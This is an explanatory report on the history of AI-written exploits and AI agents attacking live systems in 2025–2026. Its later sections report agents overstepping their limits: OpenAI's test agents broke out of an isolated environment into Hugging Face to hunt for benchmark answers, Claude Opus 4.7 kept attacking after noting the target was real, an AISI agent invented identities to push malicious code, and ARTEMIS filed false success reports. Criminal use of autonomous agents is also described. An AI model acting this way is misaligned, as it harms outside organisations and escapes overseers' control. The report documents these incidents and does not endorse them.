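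Ben Asher and colleagues called Opus 4.6 the first model they had observed writing a successful browser exploit "with minimal hand holding". This does not contradict Heelan's claim, since QuickJS is not a browser. Mozilla already knew about the bugs, so the exploits did not meet the strict form. Eleven days later, Nathaniel Oh, an outside researcher, reported that Opus 4.6 had arrived at similar techniques in his own work (*Observing Claude Opus 4.6 Converge on Browser Exploit Techniques Across Independent Research*). His report supports Anthropic's account of how the model works but cannot confirm the company's count of successes.

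### The FreeBSD flaw and Calif's claim

On 26 March 2026 FreeBSD (2026) published an advisory for CVE-2026-4747, a flaw that AISLE later tested eight openly available models on. The flaw affected file servers with a certain optional module loaded and let an attacker run code in the kernel over a network. FreeBSD credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic".

Three days later, Calif's staff gave Claude a link to the advisory and asked it to set up a vulnerable machine. Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026) puts the start at 9:45 a.m. Pacific time and the finished exploit at 5 p.m. Calif rounds this up to eight hours and estimates that Claude worked for about four of them. The exploit gave the attacker a command line with full control of the machine. Claude wrote a second exploit using a different method, and Calif reports that both worked the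 first time. The firm's list of posts, *$ cat bugs.txt*, dates the announcement to 31 March.

Calif published all 44 prompts its staff typed, which makes the human contribution unusually easy to judge. Several only asked for a better write-up, but in others the staff told Claude that the target did not use random addresses, pointed it to an earlier exploit as a model, and suggested tackling the attack in stages. They also rejected ideas that would not have worked for an attacker outside the machine. Claude wrote the code under regular supervision from people who knew what a remote exploit should look like.

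The target was also easier than most because FreeBSD places its kernel at predictable addresses and the secret-value check described above did not cover the memory that the flaw overwrites. Calif acknowledged both points. One reader commented that the exploit was equivalent to work from the 1990s. That is a fair description of the difficulty, but the attack would still have worked on current servers that had not installed the fix.

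Calif wrote that, to its knowledge, this was "the first remote kernel exploit both discovered and exploited by an AI". By the definitions used here, it is a one-day exploit, because FreeBSD had published a description of the flaw and the fix before Calif started. Calif didn't claim a zero-day in that statement, but it combined the work of two groups, since Anthropic had found the flaw and Calif had an AI write the exploit.

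Anthropic says it already had its own exploit. *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, Anthropic's public record of the flaw, contains an email to FreeBSD signed "Nicholas" and lists 19 March as the day it was sent. The email came with four test programs that together let an outsider take over a server. If the record is accurate, Anthropic had the exploit before FreeBSD knew about the flaw and ten days before Calif started work on its own exploit.

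The record is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Anthropic published it only on 2 June. The ledger dates the hash to 20 March, but the hashed document gives its creation date as 14 May, so Anthropic can't have computed the hash before then. The document also gives 20 March as the discovery date, a day after Carlini's email. In the email, he wrote that he had used a language model to find the bug and had validated it himself, but he did not name the model or mention who wrote the exploit.

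The FreeBSD developer markj (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, wrote the fix on 24 March, named Carlini as the person who reported the flaw, and noted that it allowed an attacker to run code remotely. Calif's announcement mentions another exploit by Claude that somebody had "privately shared" with the firm. That exploit needed six rounds of messages, compared with 15 for Calif's, and its brief description matches the exploit that Anthropic published later. So the Anthropic exploit very probably existed by 31 March, and Calif knew of it when the firm claimed to be first. Calif does not say when it received the other exploit.

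Calif was the first to publish a remote kernel exploit for a flaw that an AI had found, seven days before Anthropic. Anthropic was the first to publish a zero-day exploit of this flaw, on 7 April, and was first with both kinds of exploit if they are dated by when they were developed rather than published.

### Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues reported on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that the model had found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw with no human involvement after the first request. The model ran in Claude Code on an isolated machine that held the software and its source code. The instructions essentially asked it to find a vulnerability and write an exploit so that Anthropic could judge how serious the vulnerability was. After scanning hundreds of files for several hours, the model produced a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues mention that an independent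 company, evidently Calif, had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

They also write that all the exploits they discuss worked on "the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". For FreeBSD that is true but generous, since by their own account the usual defences happened not to apply to this code.

Anthropic's most quoted figure comes from repeating the March test on Firefox 147, where Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two. The target again lacked the browser's sandbox and other protections, according to a footnote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports 250 trials, five for each of 50 groups of crashes, so Mythos Preview succeeded in 72.4% of them and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%. When Anthropic repeated the test without the two easiest bugs, Mythos Preview fully or partially succeeded in 85.2% of trials.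 Because that rate includes partial successes, it does not show how many of the 181 full exploits depended on those two bugs.

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely. After several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into an exploit, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It also failed to exploit a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines. It did better at attacks on Linux by someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine, and in nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four flaws to gain full control. In January Heelan had asked AI developers to attack hard targets such as the Linux kernel and publish the number of exploits, even if it was zero. Anthropic's remote Linux result comes close to that, although it gives the number of scans and he had wanted the amount of computing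 used.

Anthropic made bigger claims that outsiders could not examine at the time. It said Mythos Preview had exploited previously unknown flaws in every major browser and operating system. Anthropic's researchers helped the model with some of the browser exploits. In one case, they worked with it to link an exploit to two others so that a web page could take over the visitor's operating system. Over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so Carlini and colleagues published hashes of some exploits instead of the details, and admitted that a hashed file could be empty.

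### Checks on the developers' figures

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) supports Anthropic's claims about finding bugs, as did Holley's count of 271, but it does not test the exploit rates Anthropic reported.

*ExploitBench* (2026) is the best outside test of exploit writing. Seunghyun Lee built it with David Brumley, the Carnegie Mellon professor whose firm won DARPA's 2016 contest. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, with the same protections enabled that users have. A model receives a vulnerable copy and the patch, so these are one-day tasks. A program checks how many of 16 stages the model has reached, up to running arbitrary code inside V8, which in a browser would be roughly equivalent to taking over one tab.

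Publicly available models reached the faulty code for nearly every flaw, but almost all of them stalled well before taking control. An unreleased model took control on 18 of the 41. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives 21 for Mythos Preview, evidently the same model, because it includes a second set of trials in which the model was reminded to use its full budget. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models and shared the transcripts, which the benchmark's developers verified. Lee wrote that he had once discussed the method Mythos Preview used on one flaw with the person who wrote the original exploit, and that they had dismissed it as too complex. Since nobody had published that method, the model can't simply have copied it.

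*ExploitGym* (2026), a successor to CyberGym from the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions, covers 898 fixed flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source software. Its main test switches security protections off and allows two hours per flaw. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview took control through the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%) and Opus 4.6 in 15. Including successes through other flaws raises the totals to 226 and 36. Anthropic again ran both models itself, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed to the benchmark.

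Both benchmarks support the claim that Mythos Preview writes exploits far better than earlier models, but they use published flaws and do not repeat the Firefox test. The only part of the FreeBSD account that an outside firm has reproduced is that a Claude model can write an exploit for the flaw.

### How far ahead the developers were

| Published | Source | Target | Protections | Result | People's part |
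|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2026 | Heelan | QuickJS, unknown bug | On, varied by scenario | Over 40 exploits, all six scenarios solved | Chose the target, built the agents |
| 6 March 2026 | Anthropic | Firefox's JavaScript engine, bugs already reported | Sandbox and others removed | Two exploits in several hundred attempts | Supplied the bugs and hints |
| 31 March 2026 | Calif | FreeBSD kernel, published flaw | Standard, but weak for this flaw | Two exploits in one day | 44 prompts |
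| 7 April 2026 | Carlini and colleagues | FreeBSD kernel, unknown flaw | Standard, but weak for this flaw | One exploit, number of attempts not given | First request, later validation |
| 7 April 2026 | Carlini and colleagues | Firefox's JavaScript engine, fixed bugs | Sandbox and others removed | 181 exploits in 250 trials | Supplied the bugs |
| May 2026 | *ExploitBench* | V8, published flaws | On | Control in 18 of 41 | Supplied the patch |
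| May 2026 | *ExploitGym* | V8, Linux and other software, published flaws | Off | Control through the intended flaw in 157 of 898 | Supplied the flaw's description and an input that triggers it |

Heelan published before the AI developers did, 47 days ahead of Anthropic's first Firefox exploits. His work was done with protections on, and its record is more open. But he depended on the developers' models, and his target was small. Anthropic was first with exploits for widely used software, 25 days before Calif, although its March exploits worked only on a weakened copy of Firefox's engine. It was also the first to report a model that found and exploited a flaw in a mainstream operating system with no human guidance along the way. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team did this work, so it counts as an achievement of a safety-motivated group as well as of a developer.

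Cheng and colleagues reported on 22 May, more than six weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, that only one other model had taken full control through any of the 41 flaws in *ExploitBench*. It had done so with two of them, using a scaffold that is not public. Anthropic expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months.

A broader definition would put Anthropic ahead of Heelan as well. In its smart-contract test of late 2025, a model had to find a flaw and then write an exploit that stole the contract's money in a simulation. The test led to the discovery of the two unknown flaws mentioned earlier. Such an exploit can drain an account, but it doesn't involve a memory bug or give the attacker control of a machine.

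### A criminal exploit in May 2026

In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had prepared a zero-day exploit, which it believed they had built with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering systems through a web page. Google warned the tool's maintainers before the criminals could begin a planned mass attack.

Google based its belief on the code. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* lists explanatory notes throughout the program and a made-up severity score for the flaw. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* adds coding patterns that are common in AI-written Python. These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the program but weaker evidence that it worked out the attack, since a person who understood the flaw could have asked a model to write the code. Google's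 analysts were fairly confident that the group had used AI in a meaningful way throughout, and that the model was neither Google's Gemini nor Mythos Preview.

Axios reports that criminals may have used AI to find the flaw as well as exploit it, while CyberScoop reports that Google had not yet determined whether AI found it. CyberScoop's account is safer to rely on because it draws on an interview with John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group.

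Google claimed only that this was the first such exploit for which it had compelling evidence, not that it was the first ever. Hultquist called it "probably the tip of the iceberg". Google did not name the tool or the group, or disclose how it had found the exploit, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning. Hultquist also told CyberScoop that Google had proved such exploits possible two years earlier with Big Sleep, though Google published no exploit for the bug Big Sleep found.

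## Attacks on live systems

Nearly all the exploits described so far ran against copies of software on the researchers' own machines. An attack on a live system can interrupt people's work or expose their data. The milestone here is a language-model agent finding and exploiting a weakness in a live system.

In February 2024 Fang and colleagues made the first claim, reporting that their GPT-4 agent had found one flaw on a real website, but outsiders could not check it. XBOW, a security start-up, published the first results confirmed by the owners of live systems in June 2025. In December 2025 a team led from Stanford University compared agents with professional testers on the same live network. Break-ins without permission are harder to date, because the people who know about them often have reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic reported in August and November 2025 that hackers had used its model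 for such attacks. In 2026 agents belonging to four AI developers entered real organisations' systems during tests or training, and these cases did not become public in the order in which they happened.

### XBOW on HackerOne

HackerOne runs a website through which organisations invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems. Some pay a reward, known as a bug bounty. Others run a vulnerability disclosure programme, which usually pays nothing but promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules. HackerOne ranks the people who report flaws. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* announced that the firm's agent had reached first place in the American ranking, and the list of posts on XBOW's website dates the announcement to 24 June 2025. The firm announced $75 million of new investment on the same day, so the ranking also helped to advertise it.

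Before HackerOne, XBOW tested the agent on capture-the-flag exercises, then on 104 test scenarios of its own, then on open-source web applications. The agent found previously unknown flaws in those applications, but it could read their source code. On HackerOne, it had only the information available to any outsider.

The agent submitted nearly 1,060 reports. By the time of the announcement, the organisations had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 without fixing them. They had marked 208 reports as duplicates, 209 as "informative", which roughly means they saw nothing to fix, and 36 as not applicable. Another 158 were new or awaiting a decision. The fixed and accepted reports make up 41% of the total, or 49% of those the organisations had decided on. Counting duplicates, which usually describe real flaws that someone else reported first, raises the second figure to about 72%.

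XBOW also wrote that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners", but its own figures contradict this, since 245 reports were marked informative or not applicable. Some of the informative ones were probably real flaws that a programme's rules excluded, as the firm explains. XBOW counts 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low severity ratings over 90 days. These 885 ratings are more than twice the number of accepted reports, so many of them must belong to reports that the owners had rejected, marked as duplicates or not yet judged.

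Other published counts differ. TechRepublic's *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard* gives 132 resolved flaws instead of 130. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives 285 reported vulnerabilities but does not explain what that number covers.

XBOW staff reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools requires. The firm describes the findings as "fully automated", which may be true of the discovery. But the acceptance rate reflects the work of both the agent and its reviewers, and XBOW did not publish how many reports the reviewers held back. Staff also helped to make the programmes' rules machine-readable and built a scoring system to pick promising targets from hundreds of thousands. One programme did not allow automatic scanners and removed XBOW.

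Much of XBOW's reliability came from its scaffold, which uses "validators" to check each suspected flaw before a person sees it. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an associate professor at New York University who works on XBOW, attributed the firm's success to checks that do not depend on a language model's opinion, although some validators do use a language model, according to the firm's post.

The ranking adds up reports, so it favors volume, and an agent that can scan thousands of websites at once has an obvious advantage over a person who tests in their spare time. Competitors also chose their own targets, so the agent never had to beat them at the same task. Most of the severity ratings were medium. Still, first place shows that an agent could find common flaws on a great many unfamiliar live sites, accurately enough that owners accepted about half the reports they judged. That was new in June 2025.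 The ranking gives little evidence of whether the agent could match an excellent human tester on a difficult target.

Individual discoveries are better evidence of skill because outsiders can look them up. XBOW lists a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product that connects staff to their employer's network, and says it affected more than 2,000 machines. Another of its discoveries, CVE-2025-49493, was in a testing product from Akamai.

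On 18 August, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the agent had also come first worldwide for the second quarter. He called the question of whether an autonomous hacker could match a human "decisively answered", and XBOW stopped competing for rank. That conclusion was premature, because nobody had yet published a comparison of an agent with human testers on a live system. XBOW had made such a comparison with five testers in August 2024, but on its 104 test scenarios.

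### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this with their own agents in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. The team came from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI. Their target was a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, five of them reachable only from inside. The university was very probably Stanford, since the researchers thank Stanford's IT staff.

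They recruited ten professionals through referrals and security communities and paid each $2,000. Each participant got an account with a student's permissions and a Kali Linux machine, and could do up to ten hours of active work over four days. The agents used the same kind of machine. The researchers asked everyone to avoid destructive actions and to stay within the agreed sections of the network. A researcher watched each agent throughout and could stop it, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network.

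Lin and colleagues built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. A supervising model keeps a task list and starts other agents to follow up anything interesting, several at a time if necessary. Another module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other rotated its supervisor among five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the detailed work. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours.

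Each valid flaw earned points for its severity and for the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting it. A flaw that a participant confirmed but did not exploit earned fewer points.

| Place | Tester | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 85.8 |
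| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| 8 | Professional | 4 of 4 | 53.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-placed professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second overall. It also came second on severity alone, and third on both difficulty and the number of valid reports, so its rank does not depend much on the scoring formula. The GPT-5 version beat five of the ten professionals, the closest of them by 0.2 points.

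The scoring formula doesn't penalize false reports, which helps the agents. The ten professionals made 71 reports, two of them false. The two versions of ARTEMIS made 22, of which seven, or about a third, were false. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed.

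Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control page for Windows machines. ARTEMIS missed it because it works badly with graphical pages. But ARTEMIS, which doesn't need a browser, got into an older server that the professionals gave up on because modern browsers wouldn't open it. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. They conclude that it had trouble noticing flaws, not exploiting them.

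The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5 came seventh when run in ARTEMIS, eleventh in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and last in CyAgent, an agent built for capture-the-flag exercises. Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused the task. Incalmo, which had completed whole attacks on simulated networks, got no further than the first scans and found nothing. But on Cybench's exercises, ARTEMIS scored about the same as CyAgent when both used the same model. The researchers think ARTEMIS's advantage lies in organising long work on a large network, which fits these results.

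The study's abstract mentions both second place and a cost of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a human tester, but these results come from different versions of the AI system. The version that cost $18 an hour came seventh, and the one that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a human tester.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Professional tests usually last one or two weeks, not ten hours. The IT staff knew about the trial and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so it did not test an active defence. Ten people are too few for statistical tests, and the winner had studied the network's public side extensively before the official start. OpenAI gave the project an unrestricted gift, though the results were not favourable to its products.

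The researchers released ARTEMIS, so anyone can run the agent, but nobody can repeat the trial because the university has fixed the flaws. Their claim to have made the first thorough comparison of agents and professionals on a live network still seems sound. XBOW had shown six months earlier that an agent could find flaws in live systems, and this academic study confirmed it on a different kind of target and under closer observation.

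### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, described an attack that the company had first noticed in mid-September. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the hackers worked for the Chinese state, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), and said that they had aimed Claude Code at about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. It estimated that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work. Critics doubted this figure because Anthropic published none of the usual traces of an attack, such as internet addresses, file fingerprints or logs, that would let other security teams look for the same intruders. Anthropic is therefore the only source for how independently the model worked. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because if people chose the targets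 and decided which access to use, they may have done the most important work in a small share of the steps. Anthropic claimed a first only for espionage. Its threat report of August 2025 had already described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

### Break-ins by developers' own agents

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can hack, usually with the safeguards in customers' versions switched off. The test machines are supposed to have no internet connection. In 2026 it emerged that several had a connection, or that the agents had made one, and that agents had entered real organisations' computer systems.

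| Developer | Organisations entered | Break-in | Public from | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three, unnamed | From April | 30 July | Anthropic, after reviewing its records |
| Google | Three companies, unnamed | May | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal*, with Google's confirmation |
| OpenAI | Medicare | June | September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 21 July |
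| Meta | One company, unnamed | Not published | 5 August | The Information, with Meta's confirmation |

The most recent of the four cases with a known event date was the first to become public. Hugging Face announced its break-in five days after it began. Anthropic took at least three months to disclose its earliest case, and Google's took more than three and a half months to become public. The main reason for the difference is that Hugging Face noticed the intruders itself. The other organisations mostly did not, so disclosure depended on when a developer checked its records and whether it then chose to make the case public.

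Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of agents had spent a weekend inside part of its infrastructure. The company said it did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They had been taking *ExploitGym*, the exploit-writing test, and had gone looking for the solutions. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers to 11 July. The agents then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code collections.

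This case has the best evidence of any because the two companies' records match. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about passwords and access keys that its agents had stored, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers in its own investigation.

OpenAI then let outside investigators into its offices for a total of six days, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR took no payment for the work (METR, 2026). According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents exchanged unauthorised messages, and 700 joined the attack. The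 report supports OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved, but not its account of how it detected and responded to the incident, which the investigators did not examine.

According to that second account, a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signs. Its report also describes agents using Hugging Face users' leaked access keys on 13 and 26 May, during unrelated work. If using somebody's account without permission counts as entering a live system, the date of OpenAI's first event changes from June to 13 May.

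Anthropic's earliest case still came first. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched the records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement. It began on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the victims on 27 July. Six runs had entered real organisations' systems. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, involving Claude Mythos 5, one victim was a security company that the model had not targeted. An unreleased research model caused the third.

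Anthropic argues that its cases were milder than OpenAI's. Its agents had an open route to the internet and used basic techniques, while OpenAI's broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. The Claude models' instructions had also assured them that they were in a simulation. These differences are real, but the simulation instructions excuse less than Anthropic suggests. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 noted in its written reasoning that the company it was attacking was real, and it carried on. The research model stopped once it worked out the same thing. As Anthropic concedes, one example of each model is too few to show whether newer models are more careful.

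Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders have had to rely on its account. But it had little motive to invent such an embarrassing story, and it said at the time that it was discussing an independent review with METR. By October, Anthropic had disclosed at least four cases, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026).

Google was less forthcoming. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a public log of these incidents, records that the company had known of its three cases since July and confirmed them only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said it had not disclosed them because Gemini had done no harm and had withdrawn each time after establishing that the target company was real. The decision is understandable, but it shows that an order based on event dates is unreliable. If nobody had asked, Google would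 not be in the table, and another developer may still have an earlier case it has not disclosed.

Meta's case is the least documented. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the victim's internal systems. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's confirmation that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Fortune (2026) dates the first report to Thursday 6 August, but Willison quoted a confirmation from the day before, so 5 August is the better date. Meta has not published the date of the break-in, and NPR (2026) could get no further details from the company.

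Two countries have a health programme called Medicare, and the one breached was very probably Australia's. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has apologised to Australia for an agent's hacking of a government website. Willison also quotes a report from the Australian parliament in which OpenAI's chief strategy officer lists what the company has changed "since the Medicare breach". The officer spoke of staff being able to stop training immediately, which suggests that the agent was being trained rather than tested.

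These cases are less independent than the list of developers implies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all hired the same testing company, Irregular, whose test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI disclosed by 5 August that one of its models had attacked a real website from that environment because the site shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. The incidents confirm that models from four developers can break into weakly protected organisations, but they are much weaker evidence of how often agents escape from a properly sealed environment. The main example of such an escape is the Hugging Face incident.

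From 25 to 28 July, while Anthropic was still notifying its victims, agents that the safety institute AISI was testing also took unauthorised action on the internet in 19 of 122 attempts. AISI had deliberately connected them to the internet. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes how one agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. None of the attempts succeeded, so AISI does not belong in the table. It published its report on 4 August, about a week after the events.

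Further cases have appeared since September, and some could change the order. Three outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. OpenAI had not disclosed this. If the attack succeeded, it falls in the same month as Google's cases. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* puts the number of organisations that OpenAI had notified by 26 September at more than 100, though not all suffered a break-in. The Wikimedia Foundation, for instance, found test edits, heavy traffic and some failed attacks. On 15 October India's cybersecurity agency said that models under test had entered Indian organisations and read confidential records. It named neither the developers nor the victims and gave no dates, so it is unclear whether these cases are new.

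### Criminals with agents, autumn 2026

Nobody wanted the break-ins in the developers' cases, but two reports from the same autumn concern deliberate ones. They bear on how much an agent does without its operator, a question that Anthropic's espionage report left open.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) covers an 8 September report by Google's threat analysts. A group, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up AI agents there that collected thousands of passwords and access keys in under six hours. The agents handled technical problems without an operator, but they started work only after the break-in and followed instructions written by people.

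Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found something closer to full autonomy. From about 2 October he could watch criminals using AI agents, because they had left the software that ran the agents open to the internet. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* describes his report, which was due out on 19 October. The most active criminal started on 25 September with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents, which seem to have used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek along with Claude Code, then tried more than 1,200 websites and broke into over 100. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated the total cost at $5,000, or about $50 per break-in.

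This is better evidence of autonomy than Anthropic gave in 2025, because an outsider watched the agents and Reuters separately identified victims from the same records. The farm-equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and two smaller firms acknowledged an incident, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating one. Most of the others did not answer, so the total of over 100 depends largely on records that the agents produced, and agents in the university trial reported break-ins that had not happened. SharkNinja said the intruder had reached only a separate site with product support information. Reuters could not establish how much data the criminal took from anyone.
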